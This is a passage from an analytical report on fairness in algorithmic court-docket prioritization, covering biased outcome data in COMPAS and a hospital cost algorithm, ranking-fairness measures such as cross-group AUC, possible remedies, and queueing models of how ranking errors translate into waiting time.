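The case against arrest data is strongest for drug crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (*Indiana Law Journal*, 2025) that biased outcome variables distort both risk scores and the tests of those scores. According to figures they cite, Black people accounted for 29 percent of drug arrests in the United States but only an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. Drug arrests include arrests for sales, which a count of users leaves out, but the pattern for marijuana possession is similar. Black and white people were equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrested Black people for possession at about twice the rate of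 white people.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest varied with the offender's race even for violent crime, which defenders of arrest data consider different because there is usually a victim who can describe the offender. The paper examined violent incidents with one victim and one offender that police agencies in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. It acknowledges that the racial makeup of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the makeup of arrests. But a racial difference in the likelihood of arrest, in either direction, would distort a comparison between groups.

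Arrests for violence are probably a better target than arrests for any offense, but they are much rarer and so harder to predict. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that many risk tools still count any new arrest or conviction, including those for drugs.

### The *Indiana Law Journal* study

Using ProPublica's data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first tested whether race affected the scores of people who were otherwise alike. They did this with three methods. One gives some people more weight so that the Black and non-Black groups have similar characteristics. Another compares only people who closely resemble each other. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. Depending on the method, Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of comparable people, and Hispanic defendants' scores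 were 5 to 9 percent higher.

Like ProPublica's regression, these methods can adjust only for what is in the file. The article also describes the range of 12 to 19 percent inconsistently, first as a difference in risk scores and later as a difference in recidivism rates.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the data, counting scores of 6 to 10 as high risk. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labeled high risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The article's main figure, that the model amplified the disparity by about 20 percent, is based on the inverse ratio, which compares other defendants with Black defendants. That ratio fell from 0.48 to 0.38, so its distance from an equal ratio of 1 grew by about a fifth.

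This result comes from an ordinary regression, not from COMPAS, whose exact formula is secret. The regression seems to have been trained to predict COMPAS's own labels, since the data on who had reoffended was in a second file. If so, the experiment shows what can happen when a model copies earlier judgments, but it does not directly show that a model trained on arrests will exaggerate a disparity in arrests.

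At least part of the widening could occur if the model must give a single answer for each profile. Suppose 60 percent of people with one profile have a high-risk label, and 40 percent of people with another. The model is right most often if it predicts high risk for everyone with the first profile and nobody with the second, which turns a 60 to 40 difference in the labels into a 100 to 0 difference in the predictions.

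The researchers adjusted the model until it labeled Black and non-Black defendants high risk at nearly equal rates. They then compared both versions with new arrests over two years, using data corrected for the follow-up error Barenstein had found.

| | Black, standard model | Black, adjusted model | Non-Black, standard model | Non-Black, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, but no new arrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
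| Low risk, but a new arrest | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The total number of mistakes rose from 321 to 424. The adjusted model wrongly flagged almost nobody, mainly because it flagged far fewer people. Based on the counts, it flagged 277 fewer people, and 190 of those missing flags would have been correct according to the arrest record.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this loss of accuracy does not necessarily harm society. If the police arrest Black offenders more readily, some of the 250 people are no more dangerous than white people who did the same things and were never caught. That is a good reason not to treat a drop in measured accuracy as a drop in public safety, but it doesn't show that the adjusted model predicts crime better. Missed arrests also rose among non-Black defendants, from 124 to 171, which a correction for the over-arrest of Black people would not require. Cofone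 and Khern-am-nuai accept that an adjustment could overcorrect or undercorrect, and without an independent measure of offending nobody can tell which happened here.

### Five possible targets for a court

A court that wants software to rank its cases must also choose something in its records for the software to predict. Urgency is even harder to find in records than crime is, so developers will be tempted to use whatever data the court already stores.

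| Target | What the record contains | Whose need it understates | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the charge | The offense that police or prosecutors chose | Victims whose complaints led to a minor charge, and everyone in civil and family cases, which have no charge | Grave cases that can wait go ahead of lesser ones that cannot |
| Harm from delay | Scattered notes about custody, lost homes or fading evidence | People without lawyers, and anyone harmed outside the court's view | The tool treats a silent file as a harmless wait |
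| Likely sentence | Sentences after conviction | People in cases that ended without a conviction, and defendants who tend to get short sentences | Expected punishment takes the place of need |
| Expected hearing length | The length of earlier hearings, or lawyers' estimates | People whose hearings were too short because they had no lawyer or interpreter | Complicated or convenient cases look urgent |
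| Past priority decisions | The tier or date that staff chose | People whose urgency the staff overlooked | The tool repeats old oversights and may enlarge them |

Only harm from delay measures urgency, and it is the closest to the "human impact of delay" that English criminal courts must now consider. It also takes the most work to record, because someone would have to ask people how waiting would affect them and follow up later to find out what happened.

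The charge is an attractive prediction target because it is available from the first day of a criminal case, but it reflects decisions by police and prosecutors. If officers tend to record one community's complaints of stalking as minor harassment, that community's cases will rank lower, and testing the score against the recorded charges won't reveal the problem.

A score trained to predict sentences also reflects the habits of judges. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research from Virginia in which judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. Defendants under 23 got sentences almost 30 percent shorter than those of older defendants at the same risk level. A tool that ranked cases by expected sentence would therefore tend to put a 19-year-old's case behind a 40-year-old's, even if the wait would make the younger defendant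 miss a school year.

Records of how much time cases take have a different weakness, because they partly describe the court. Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar (2023), in *Predicting delays in Indian lower courts using AutoML and Decision Forests*, used details known at filing to predict how long a case would take to reach a decision. Hearing length is a different measure, but it also depends on local practice. Their best model was 81.4 percent accurate at predicting whether a case would take more than three years. In an earlier model that sorted cases into five time bands, the court, district and state contributed almost half of the information behind the predictions. A long estimate may therefore reflect a slow courthouse more than the dispute itself.

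#### Learning from staff

A model trained on past priority decisions learns to predict which cases staff moved up, including those they moved up because a lawyer kept telephoning. These decisions may still look like the safest choice because they exist in large numbers and reflect the judgment of people who know the work.

Mortgage lending offers a parallel. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of US mortgage applications that trained a model on lenders' past approvals and denials. Black applicants were already less likely to be approved, and the model widened that disparity by more than 13 percent. Requiring nearly equal approval rates raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, but it also increased by 362 percent the rate of approvals that the lenders' records counted as mistakes. As with COMPAS, how many of those were real mistakes depends on how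 much one trusts the past decisions.

*Beyond Efficiency* (Yogesh D., 2026) reports that India's draft rules on AI in courts list docket prioritization as a permitted use. It warns that a tool trained on historical court data could reproduce disparities in how courts listed certain kinds of case for hearing, but it gives no example of a court where this has happened.

### Four cases in two orders

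Here are four invented cases with a plausible ranking by severity and by urgency.

| Case | Severity | Urgency | Expected hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A murder from 1994. The DNA evidence is secure, and the defendant is already serving a life sentence for another crime. | 1st | 3rd | 3 weeks |
| A $40 million fraud. The evidence is all in documents, and the defendants are on bail. | 2nd | 4th | 3 months |
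| A robbery. The only witness is 86 and is losing her memory. | 3rd | 2nd | 2 days |
| An illegal lockout. A landlord changed the locks, and the tenant and her two children are sleeping in a car. | 4th | 1st | 1 hour |

The four cases form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on only one pair, with both placing the murder ahead of the fraud. If the court has two openings this month, it would hear the murder and the fraud when ranking by severity, but the lockout and the robbery when ranking by urgency. A tool that reproduced the severity ranking perfectly would have no errors when measured against that ranking, but it would give both openings to the two least urgent cases.

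Ranking the four cases from the shortest hearing to the longest happens to match their order of urgency exactly, so a court that tested only these files might wrongly conclude that hearing length is a good substitute for urgency. A quarrel over a $200 deposit also takes an hour, and this ranking would put it ahead of the robbery too.

No software could produce the urgency order if the tenant's form had no space to mention the car.

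### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of software that ranks people by need but was trained to predict the wrong thing comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

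The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

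The score was close to calibrated for cost. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But the score was badly miscalibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

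Both results can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poorer patients find it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and the researchers also point to distrust and to doctors' treatment of Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

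To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and examined the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

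| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice among the three nearly doubled the Black share of the group that would get help. All three did reasonably well at finding expensive and ill patients, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice unimportant.

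When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same data and training process but trained the score to predict an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and they were still working on a version for general use when the study appeared.

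The health care example is a closer comparison for a court than COMPAS. Under COMPAS, heavily policed people can lose their freedom because their longer records raise their risk scores. People with poor access to care have thinner records, so they get lower scores and less help. A case-ranking tool also mostly provides help, in the form of earlier hearings, so the main concern is people with thin files. A tool trained on the number of motions filed or the hours judges spent on a case would favor people who could afford to file more paperwork.

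The hospital could compare the score with blood tests and diagnoses, which gave the researchers a separate measure of need. A court has no such measure of urgency, so it would need people to judge a sample of files without seeing the scores.

### Missing outcomes and feedback

Even a well-chosen target outcome goes unrecorded in many cases, and the ranking can affect which ones. A court usually learns how serious a matter was by hearing it. If the tool puts a case near the bottom and the parties settle or give up, the court never learns whether the low score was right. Developers who train the next version on completed hearings will have far more evidence about cases the tool ranked high than about those it ranked low. The tool can then keep underestimating the same kind of case without anyone noticing.

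Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Their source covered cases filed from 2010 to 2018, with outcomes up to 2020. They used only the cases from 2010, because later filings would have biased the model toward disputes that ended quickly. They also kept cases with no decision date and put them in the longest category, more than 10 years. Both choices were sensible, but the first meant the model was trained on data from courts as they were a decade earlier. Even with the second, the five-band model wrongly put 93 percent of the cases in the longest category in the 5-to-10-year band.

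Delay can also change the outcome that the court records. Suppose two districts each have 100 assault cases, 30 of them grave. The first version of a tool ranks the eastern district's cases lower, perhaps because its police write shorter reports. During the longer wait, witnesses in 9 of the 30 grave eastern cases move away or lose patience, and prosecutors drop the charges. The database marks these cases "dismissed", the same code it uses for baseless complaints.

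The next version of the tool is trained on records that show 30 percent of western cases as grave but only 21 percent of eastern ones. It ranks eastern cases even lower, so they wait longer and more of them collapse. The tool looks accurate throughout when checked against the court's records, because it predicted fewer grave cases in the east and the records show fewer. These numbers are invented, and how often this happens in real courts is an open question, but it requires only that delay makes some cases collapse and that the database doesn't record why.

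Successful ranking can distort the record in the opposite direction. If a court hears every lockout within a day, few tenants spend long without a home, and a model trained on recorded harm may then predict little harm from lockouts. Obermeyer and colleagues had to rule out a similar effect, because a care program that greatly improved its patients' health would have made their high scores look wrong.

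Courts can limit both kinds of distortion with ordinary record-keeping. Staff could write down how urgent a case looks before anyone sees the score, and keep that note whatever happens later. The database could have a separate code for cases that collapse after a long wait. Someone could also read a random sample of low-ranked files each month. If 5 out of 50 turn out to be urgent, roughly one in ten low-ranked cases may be misplaced, which the court could not have learned from completed hearings alone.

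## Comparing groups in a ranked list

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether a medium COMPAS score should count as high risk, but each tested the score at a fixed threshold. A ranked list has no fixed threshold, because the cut-off depends on how many cases the court can hear. If it can hear 12 cases this week, the cut-off comes after the 12th case, whatever its score. The score needed for a hearing that week rises if a judge falls ill and drops if a second courtroom opens.

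The result of a fairness test can change with the cut-off. Chouldechova found that COMPAS met predictive parity only with a threshold of 4 or higher. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested a rule that chooses a threshold by weighing missed cases, wasted effort and gaps between groups, then raises the threshold if it would flag more people than resources allow. The resource limit set the threshold in 81 percent of 9,000 test configurations on three datasets, including the COMPAS data. That share was only 32 percent when the rule gave missed cases little weight.

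Capacity, the share of people the rule could flag, also had a large effect on the results. As it rose from 10 to 40 percent, average recall (the share of true cases found) rose from 26 to 68 percent, and the gap in recall between groups narrowed from 14 to 11 percentage points. A vendor's figures for one capacity may therefore be wrong for a court with a different capacity.

### An eight-case docket

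Suppose a court has eight pending cases, four from group A and four from group B. Two cases in each group are urgent.

| Place | Group | Score | True status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | Urgent |
| 2 | A | 8 | Urgent |
| 3 | A | 7 | Routine |
| 4 | A | 6 | Routine |
| 5 | B | 5 | Urgent |
| 6 | B | 4 | Urgent |
| 7 | B | 3 | Routine |
| 8 | B | 2 | Routine |

The tool orders each group's cases perfectly, so the AUC is 1.0 for both, and the tool passes the test that Northpointe called accuracy equity. Yet every urgent B case ranks below every routine A case. A court with four hearing slots would hear all four A cases, including the two routine ones, and no B cases. The impossibility results can't justify this ranking, because they apply only when base rates differ, and here the base rate is 50 percent in both groups.

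The AUC for the whole docket is not much of a warning either. The urgent case ranks higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs of an urgent and a routine case, so the AUC is 0.75, above the 0.70 that equivant called the increasingly accepted standard.

Comparing the groups' errors at the actual cut-off reveals the problem, but what it reveals depends on the number of slots.

| Hearing slots | Urgent A cases missed | Urgent B cases missed | Routine A cases heard | Routine B cases heard |
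|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 6 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With two or four slots, the false negative rates are 0 percent for A and 100 percent for B. With six slots, both rates are 0 percent, and only the false positive rates differ. A court should therefore run this check for every number of slots it is likely to have.

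Other checks from the COMPAS dispute work less well here. With four slots, group B has no positive predictive value because the court has flagged none of its cases. Testing calibration within groups one score at a time also fails because no score appears in both groups. Combining scores 4 to 7 exposes the error, since both of B's cases in that range are urgent and neither of A's is.

The easiest check is to count how many of the top four cases come from each group. If none come from B, a court should be worried, but the order could still be correct, because B's cases might all be routine.

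### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed measuring this kind of error with the *cross-group AUC*, or *xAUC*. It is the probability that a random member of one group who has the outcome scores above a random member of the other group who does not have it. Two groups have two xAUCs, one in each direction. In the eight-case docket, the xAUC is 1.0 for urgent A cases against routine B cases, because the A case always ranks higher, and 0 for urgent B cases against routine A cases, because the B case never does.

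Kallus and Zhou applied the measure to a logistic regression that they trained on the COMPAS data, so their figures describe that model, not COMPAS itself. They also reversed the usual direction of the score, so that a high score was good for the defendant. The positive outcome was *not* reoffending within two years, and the negative outcome was violent reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
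|---|---|---|
| AUC within the group | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| xAUC: non-reoffenders in this group against violent reoffenders in the other | 0.604 | 0.813 |

The model was slightly better at ranking Black defendants, as measured by within-group AUC. But when it compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who reoffended violently, it put them in the wrong order about 40 percent of the time. With the races reversed, the error rate was about 19 percent. Kallus and Zhou also found 15 white reoffenders whom the model ranked as safer than nearly every Black non-reoffender. A second model, built specifically for ranking, had similar error rates (about 40 and 17 percent), so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the gap.

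An xAUC gap is not proof of bias, however. In the earlier example, a tool sorts 100 family cases and 100 contract cases with perfectly calibrated scores, and its AUC is 0.80 for each type. An urgent family case outranks a routine contract case 96 percent of the time, but an urgent contract case outranks a routine family case only 64 percent of the time. The gap exists because half of the family cases are urgent and only a fifth of the contract cases are, so calibrated scores put family cases higher. Kallus and Zhou recommend xAUC for diagnosing problems. A court that finds a gap should check whether cases with similar scores are equally urgent in both groups, as they are in the family and contract example but not in the eight-case docket.

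### Later measures

For more than two groups, *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) uses a table showing how often a better item from one group outranks a worse item from another group or the same group. Five types of case would produce 25 figures, many based on few cases, so the researchers also suggest an average for each group. In the eight-case docket, urgent A cases outrank 100 percent of routine cases and urgent B cases outrank 50 percent.

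Narasimhan and colleagues also point out that people may be poor judges of comparisons across groups. Someone who knows sports videos can rank them reliably, as can someone who knows cooking shows, but their ratings may not reliably show whether a given sports video is better than a given cooking show. Where cross-group judgments are unreliable, Narasimhan and colleagues would allow a developer to test only the order within each group. Courts have the same difficulty, since a family judge may not know how urgent an insolvency case is. But a court that tested only within groups would pass the eight-case docket.

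Groups with equal xAUC can still be treated unequally at the top of the list, because xAUC averages over all cut-offs. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) gives a lending example in which good borrowers from two groups are equally likely to outrank a bad borrower. At one strict cut-off, the bank still rejects 30 percent of good borrowers in one group and 60 percent in the other. Equal areas under the two groups' curves guarantee only that the curves cross somewhere, and the bank may not want to use the cut-off at that point.

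One solution is to match the groups' score distributions at several points in the range that matters. In a test with a model trained on the COMPAS data, equalizing an AUC-based measure still left slightly more errors against Black non-reoffenders in the top quarter of scores. Matching the distributions at two points near the top made the groups' error curves almost identical in that region, with little loss of overall AUC.

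*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates xAUC only for people near the top of the list, such as the top 30 percent. A court with few slots might choose this *partial xAUC*, but it can fail to detect that a group has been shut out. If the top section contains no valid pairs for a comparison, *FairPOT* sets the partial xAUC for that comparison to zero. The top four places in the eight-case docket contain no B cases, so both partial xAUCs are zero and the measure shows no gap between the groups. A court that uses it should also compare the share of each group's urgent cases that reached the top section.

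### When a high place helps

A high COMPAS score can lead to a defendant being jailed, but a high place in a court queue usually brings help sooner, so in a queue a false negative is worse than a false positive. The pattern ProPublica found, with higher scores and more false positives for one group, would tend to favor that group in a queue instead of harming it.

False positives in a queue still do harm, but mostly to people in other cases. If a court has exactly as many slots as urgent cases, every routine case it hears displaces an urgent one. In the eight-case docket with four slots, A's two routine cases get early hearings in place of B's two urgent cases.

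A project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had to deal with this difference. According to *Case Study* (2020), the office wanted to prepare individual plans for people likely to return on misdemeanor charges, so that it could offer them social services instead of relying on ordinary prosecution. The office assumed that the extra attention would benefit them, and the researchers said it should keep testing that assumption. They treated false positives mainly as wasted staff time and looked for unfairness among the people the model missed.

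However, the program had so few places that false negative rates were almost useless for comparing groups. Of 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or jail booking, 18,374 had a new case or booking in the first half of 2017. The researchers assumed that staff could prepare for 150 people, so even a perfect list would have missed more than 99 percent of those who returned. They compared ratios of recall, the share of returning people who were on the list, because ratios made small differences easier to see, and found that the model underrepresented Hispanic people. Bringing every group close to the highest group's recall, 0.81 percent, would have taken 218 places instead of 150.

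A similar program in Johnson County, Kansas, offered mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that chose 100 people a month. In its final historical test, 82 of the 100 people it ranked highest returned to jail within a year. That figure measures how many of the model's choices were correct. It does not measure whether the model missed people from one group more often than people from another, which the Los Angeles researchers checked.

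### When an early date hurts

An early hearing can also be a burden, or it can help one side of a case at the other's expense. These are plausible examples:

| Case | Who may want an early date | Who may want more time |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | A landlord who is losing rent | A tenant looking for a lawyer or a new home |
| Assault with an elderly witness | A victim who fears the witness will forget | A defendant whose lawyer is still tracing other witnesses |
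| Injury claim | An insurer hoping for a small award | A patient whose doctors can't yet say whether she will recover |
| Custody dispute | A parent who rarely sees the child | The parent the child now lives with |

A tool that treats every early date as a benefit will misjudge who gains from its ranking, because some parties want more time. Wanting more time doesn't always justify getting it, since a defendant may be hoping that an elderly witness forgets. When the parties belong to different groups, it is also unclear which group the case should count toward. If most landlords in a court are white and most tenants are Black, moving evictions up the list could look like a benefit to white people or to Black people, depending on whose race the auditor uses. An audit should therefore report results separately for those who bring cases and those who answer them.

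A hearing date can cause problems for a defendant even when a quick hearing would help. *End-to-End Optimization and Learning of Fair Court Schedules* (Dinh, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) points out that US criminal courts usually give defendants' scheduling preferences the least weight. A defendant with an insecure job, a child to look after or no transport may miss a hearing, and the court may respond with arrest or detention. Moving a case up at short notice could make a missed hearing more likely.

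Dinh and colleagues propose predicting how likely each defendant is to attend court in each time slot, then choosing a schedule that gives extra weight to those least likely to attend. They built artificial data because no suitable court dataset existed. A court could get some of the same benefit by asking people which days they cannot attend.

### Possible remedies

#### Separate lists by type of case

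If the court in the eight-case docket kept separate lists for A and B and gave each two slots, it would hear all four urgent cases. Separate lists make most sense when the groups are types of case, because judges can then compare cases of the same type.

If a court keeps separate lists, someone must still divide the hearing slots between them. Suppose it has ten slots, 12 urgent family cases and 3 urgent contract cases. An equal split would leave 7 urgent family cases waiting while the court heard 2 routine contract cases. Dividing the slots in proportion to the number of urgent cases would work better, but the court would then need a common standard of urgency, and separate lists were meant to avoid that comparison.

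#### Adjusting one group's scores

Adding 4 points to every B score would also fix the eight-case docket, because the four urgent cases would then have the four highest scores. Kallus and Zhou tried a more complicated adjustment to Black defendants' scores in their COMPAS model. The adjustment brought the two xAUCs to 0.724 and 0.716, while the overall AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.730. They offered this as an illustration and warned that practical barriers and fairness to individuals might rule it out.

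The main objection to adjusting scores by group is that it can treat two equally urgent cases differently. *Case Study* replies that choosing a fairer but less accurate model has the same effect less visibly, since some people lose a place that the more accurate model would have given them. That is true, but it doesn't make the adjustment fair to the person who loses the place. The argument for adjusting is strongest when the original scores understate one group's urgency, as in the eight-case docket. If the scores are already right, changing them makes the order less accurate.

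Such adjustments may also be unlawful when the groups are defined by race or sex. Singh and colleagues insist on one threshold for everyone, partly because a 1991 US law bars different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. That law does not cover court calendars, and *Case Study* reports that legal scholars disagree about how far similar principles limit changes to an algorithm.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. Kallus and Zhou's adjustment lowered the overall AUC by only 0.013. In Singh and colleagues' test on the COMPAS data, where only 25 percent of people could be selected, a single threshold found 41 percent of reoffenders but left a gap of 32 percentage points between groups. The method they compared it with, which equalized error rates, removed the gap but found only 24.5 percent of reoffenders, no better than choosing at random. That method was simple, so a better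 one might lose much less accuracy.

Requiring equal recall can have severe drawbacks when slots are scarce and the tool has much more information about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that the requirement can then send most of the slots to the group the tool has the least information about. Suppose each group has 100 cases, 20 of them urgent, and the court has 12 slots. The tool identifies every urgent case in group A with certainty, but group B's files contain so little information that it gives every B case a 20 percent chance of being urgent.

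| Rule | Slots for A | Slots for B | Urgent cases heard, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear as many urgent cases as possible | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal recall | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 6 | 6 | 7.2 |

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose the rule in the last row as a compromise. It compares the number of urgent cases heard in each group with the number the court could have heard if it had given that group every slot. Those maximums are 12 for A and 2.4 for B, so giving each group six slots gets each to half its maximum. With two groups, a list made under this rule always includes at least half as many urgent cases as the best possible list, provided that the court can choose freely within each group. In this example, the court still hears almost five fewer urgent cases than it would with the best possible list, and fuller files for group B would reduce that loss.

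#### Random tie-breaking

A tool that scores hundreds of cases from 1 to 10 will produce many ties. If 30 cases have a score of 7 and the court has 10 slots left, a lottery would give each case a one-in-three chance of a slot. Sorting ties by case number would favor the people who filed first, who may be those who already had lawyers.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) makes a broader case for lotteries, drawing on the philosopher John Broome. If several people have a claim to something scarce, a lottery respects the claims of those who lose by giving them a chance. Always choosing the same kind of candidate can also prevent decision-makers from learning about the others. A court that heard a few randomly chosen cases from lower on the list would get evidence about whether the tool had ranked them correctly.

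A lottery may pass over emergencies, because cases with equal scores aren't necessarily equally urgent. A clerk who read the 30 tied files might find the emergencies among them. A lottery also helps only the cases in the draw, so breaking ties at random would change nothing on the eight-case docket, which has no ties. If the court instead treated scores from 4 to 7 as one priority tier and drew lots for the last two of its four slots, it would hear one of B's two urgent cases on average.

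## How ranking errors become waiting time

Separate lists, adjusted scores and lotteries all change which cases a court hears first, but not how many it can hear. When the number of hearings is fixed, moving one case forward moves others back. A ranking error therefore makes somebody wait longer, and queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, provides a way to estimate how much longer.

### A queue with two classes

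Suppose one courtroom finishes each case before starting the next. Cases arrive at random. The court takes flagged cases first, and within each class it hears cases in order of arrival. The *load*, ρ, is the share of time the courtroom is busy, which equals the number of new cases a day multiplied by the average hearing length in days. Flagged cases account for part of the load, ρ₁, and unflagged cases for the rest, ρ₂. Let R be the average time a new case must wait for the current hearing to finish, counting zero if the courtroom is free.

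Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the average waits from these quantities.

- A new flagged case waits for R and for the flagged cases already in line. If flagged cases wait W₁ days on average, those in line need ρ₁W₁ days of hearings. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁).
- A new unflagged case waits for R, for the flagged cases in line (ρ₁W₁), for the unflagged cases in line (ρ₂W₂), and for flagged cases that arrive later and overtake it (ρ₁W₂). Solving for its wait gives W₂ = R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

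If the court ignores the flags and hears cases in order of arrival, the average wait is R/(1 − ρ).

Suppose the courtroom completes an average of one hearing a day, with many short hearings and a few long ones (an exponential distribution), and 0.9 new cases arrive each day. The load is 90 percent and R is 0.9 days, so the average wait in first-come order is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 days. If the tool flags 20 percent of cases, ρ₁ is 0.18. Flagged cases wait an average of 0.9 ÷ 0.82 = 1.1 days, and the others wait an average of 11.0 days. The average over all cases is still 9 days.

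Kleinrock (1965), in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*, proved that ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ is the same under every rule in a large class of queueing rules. If flagged and unflagged hearings have the same average length, the average wait is also the same under all of these rules.

In a single courtroom, changing the order of cases doesn't change the total you get by multiplying each case's wait by the length of its own hearing and adding the results. *On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) gives a very short proof, which swaps two neighboring cases in the schedule. Suppose one needs a one-day hearing and the other a five-day trial. If the short one goes first, the long one waits one extra day, which adds 1 × 5 = 5 to the total. If the long one goes first, the short one waits five extra days, which adds 5 × 1 = 5. The total is the same after each swap, and such swaps can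 turn any schedule into any other, so every schedule has the same total.

The law allows the average wait to change with the order of hearings. In the same example, the average extra wait for the two cases is half a day in one order and two and a half days in the other. A court can reduce its average wait by hearing short matters first, but not by ranking on urgency alone, unless urgent hearings also tend to be short.

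*Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues* (2018) explains that with two classes, the possible pairs of average waits lie on a straight line. At one end of the line in the example, the court hears flagged cases first, and they wait 1.1 days on average while the rest wait 11.0. At the other end, the court hears unflagged cases first, and flagged cases wait 32.1 days while the rest wait 3.2. There are four unflagged cases for every flagged one, so each day saved for the average flagged case adds a quarter of a day to the average unflagged case's wait, which is a good trade if the flags are right.

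### What unequal errors cost in days

Suppose half of the cases come from people with lawyers and half from people without. In each group, 20 percent of cases are urgent, and the tool wrongly flags 8.75 percent of the routine ones. It finds 80 percent of the urgent cases from people with lawyers but only 50 percent of those from people without, perhaps because their files are thinner. It still flags 20 percent of all cases, so the waits above apply.

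An urgent case with a lawyer has an 80 percent chance of the short wait and a 20 percent chance of the long one, so its average wait is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 11.0 = 3.1 days. An urgent case without a lawyer waits 6.0 days on average. The gap depends heavily on the load.

| Average wait in days | 60% load | 90% load | 95% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.5 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| Flagged | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
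| Unflagged | 1.7 | 11.0 | 23.5 |
| Urgent, with a lawyer | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Urgent, without a lawyer | 1.2 | 6.0 | 12.3 |

The tool and its error rates are the same in every column. At a 60 percent load, the gap is about seven hours, which hardly anyone would notice, but at 95 percent it is almost a week. Readers therefore can't tell much about harm from a vendor's table of false negative rates unless they also know the court's load.

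The three-day gap between the two groups appears only among urgent cases, and comparing average waits would mostly hide it because routine cases dominate both averages. At a 90 percent load, cases with lawyers wait 8.7 days on average and cases without lawyers wait 9.3.

The formulas also show how much false positives delay the urgent cases that the tool missed. If the false positive rate rose to 40 percent in both groups and the tool found no more urgent cases than before, unflagged cases would wait 15.1 days instead of 11.0, and urgent cases without lawyers would wait 8.3 days instead of 6.0.

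The court has two obvious ways to help those people. If it improved the tool until it found 80 percent of urgent cases in both groups, urgent cases would wait 3.2 days in each. If it kept the flawed tool but got through 10 percent more hearings, urgent cases would wait 1.7 days with a lawyer and 2.9 without. Extra hearings would therefore help people without a lawyer slightly more than fixing the tool, though a gap between the groups would remain. At a 60 percent load, neither change would make much difference.

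### Evidence from medical triage

The closest research on flagging software and waiting times comes from medicine, where programs scan medical images such as X-rays and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration modeled such a list in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In their main example, one radiologist spends an average of 10 minutes on each image, and 10 percent of patients have the disease. The software flags 95 percent of patients with the disease and 11 percent of those without it. A flagged image interrupts whatever the radiologist is reading, which would be unusual in a courtroom.

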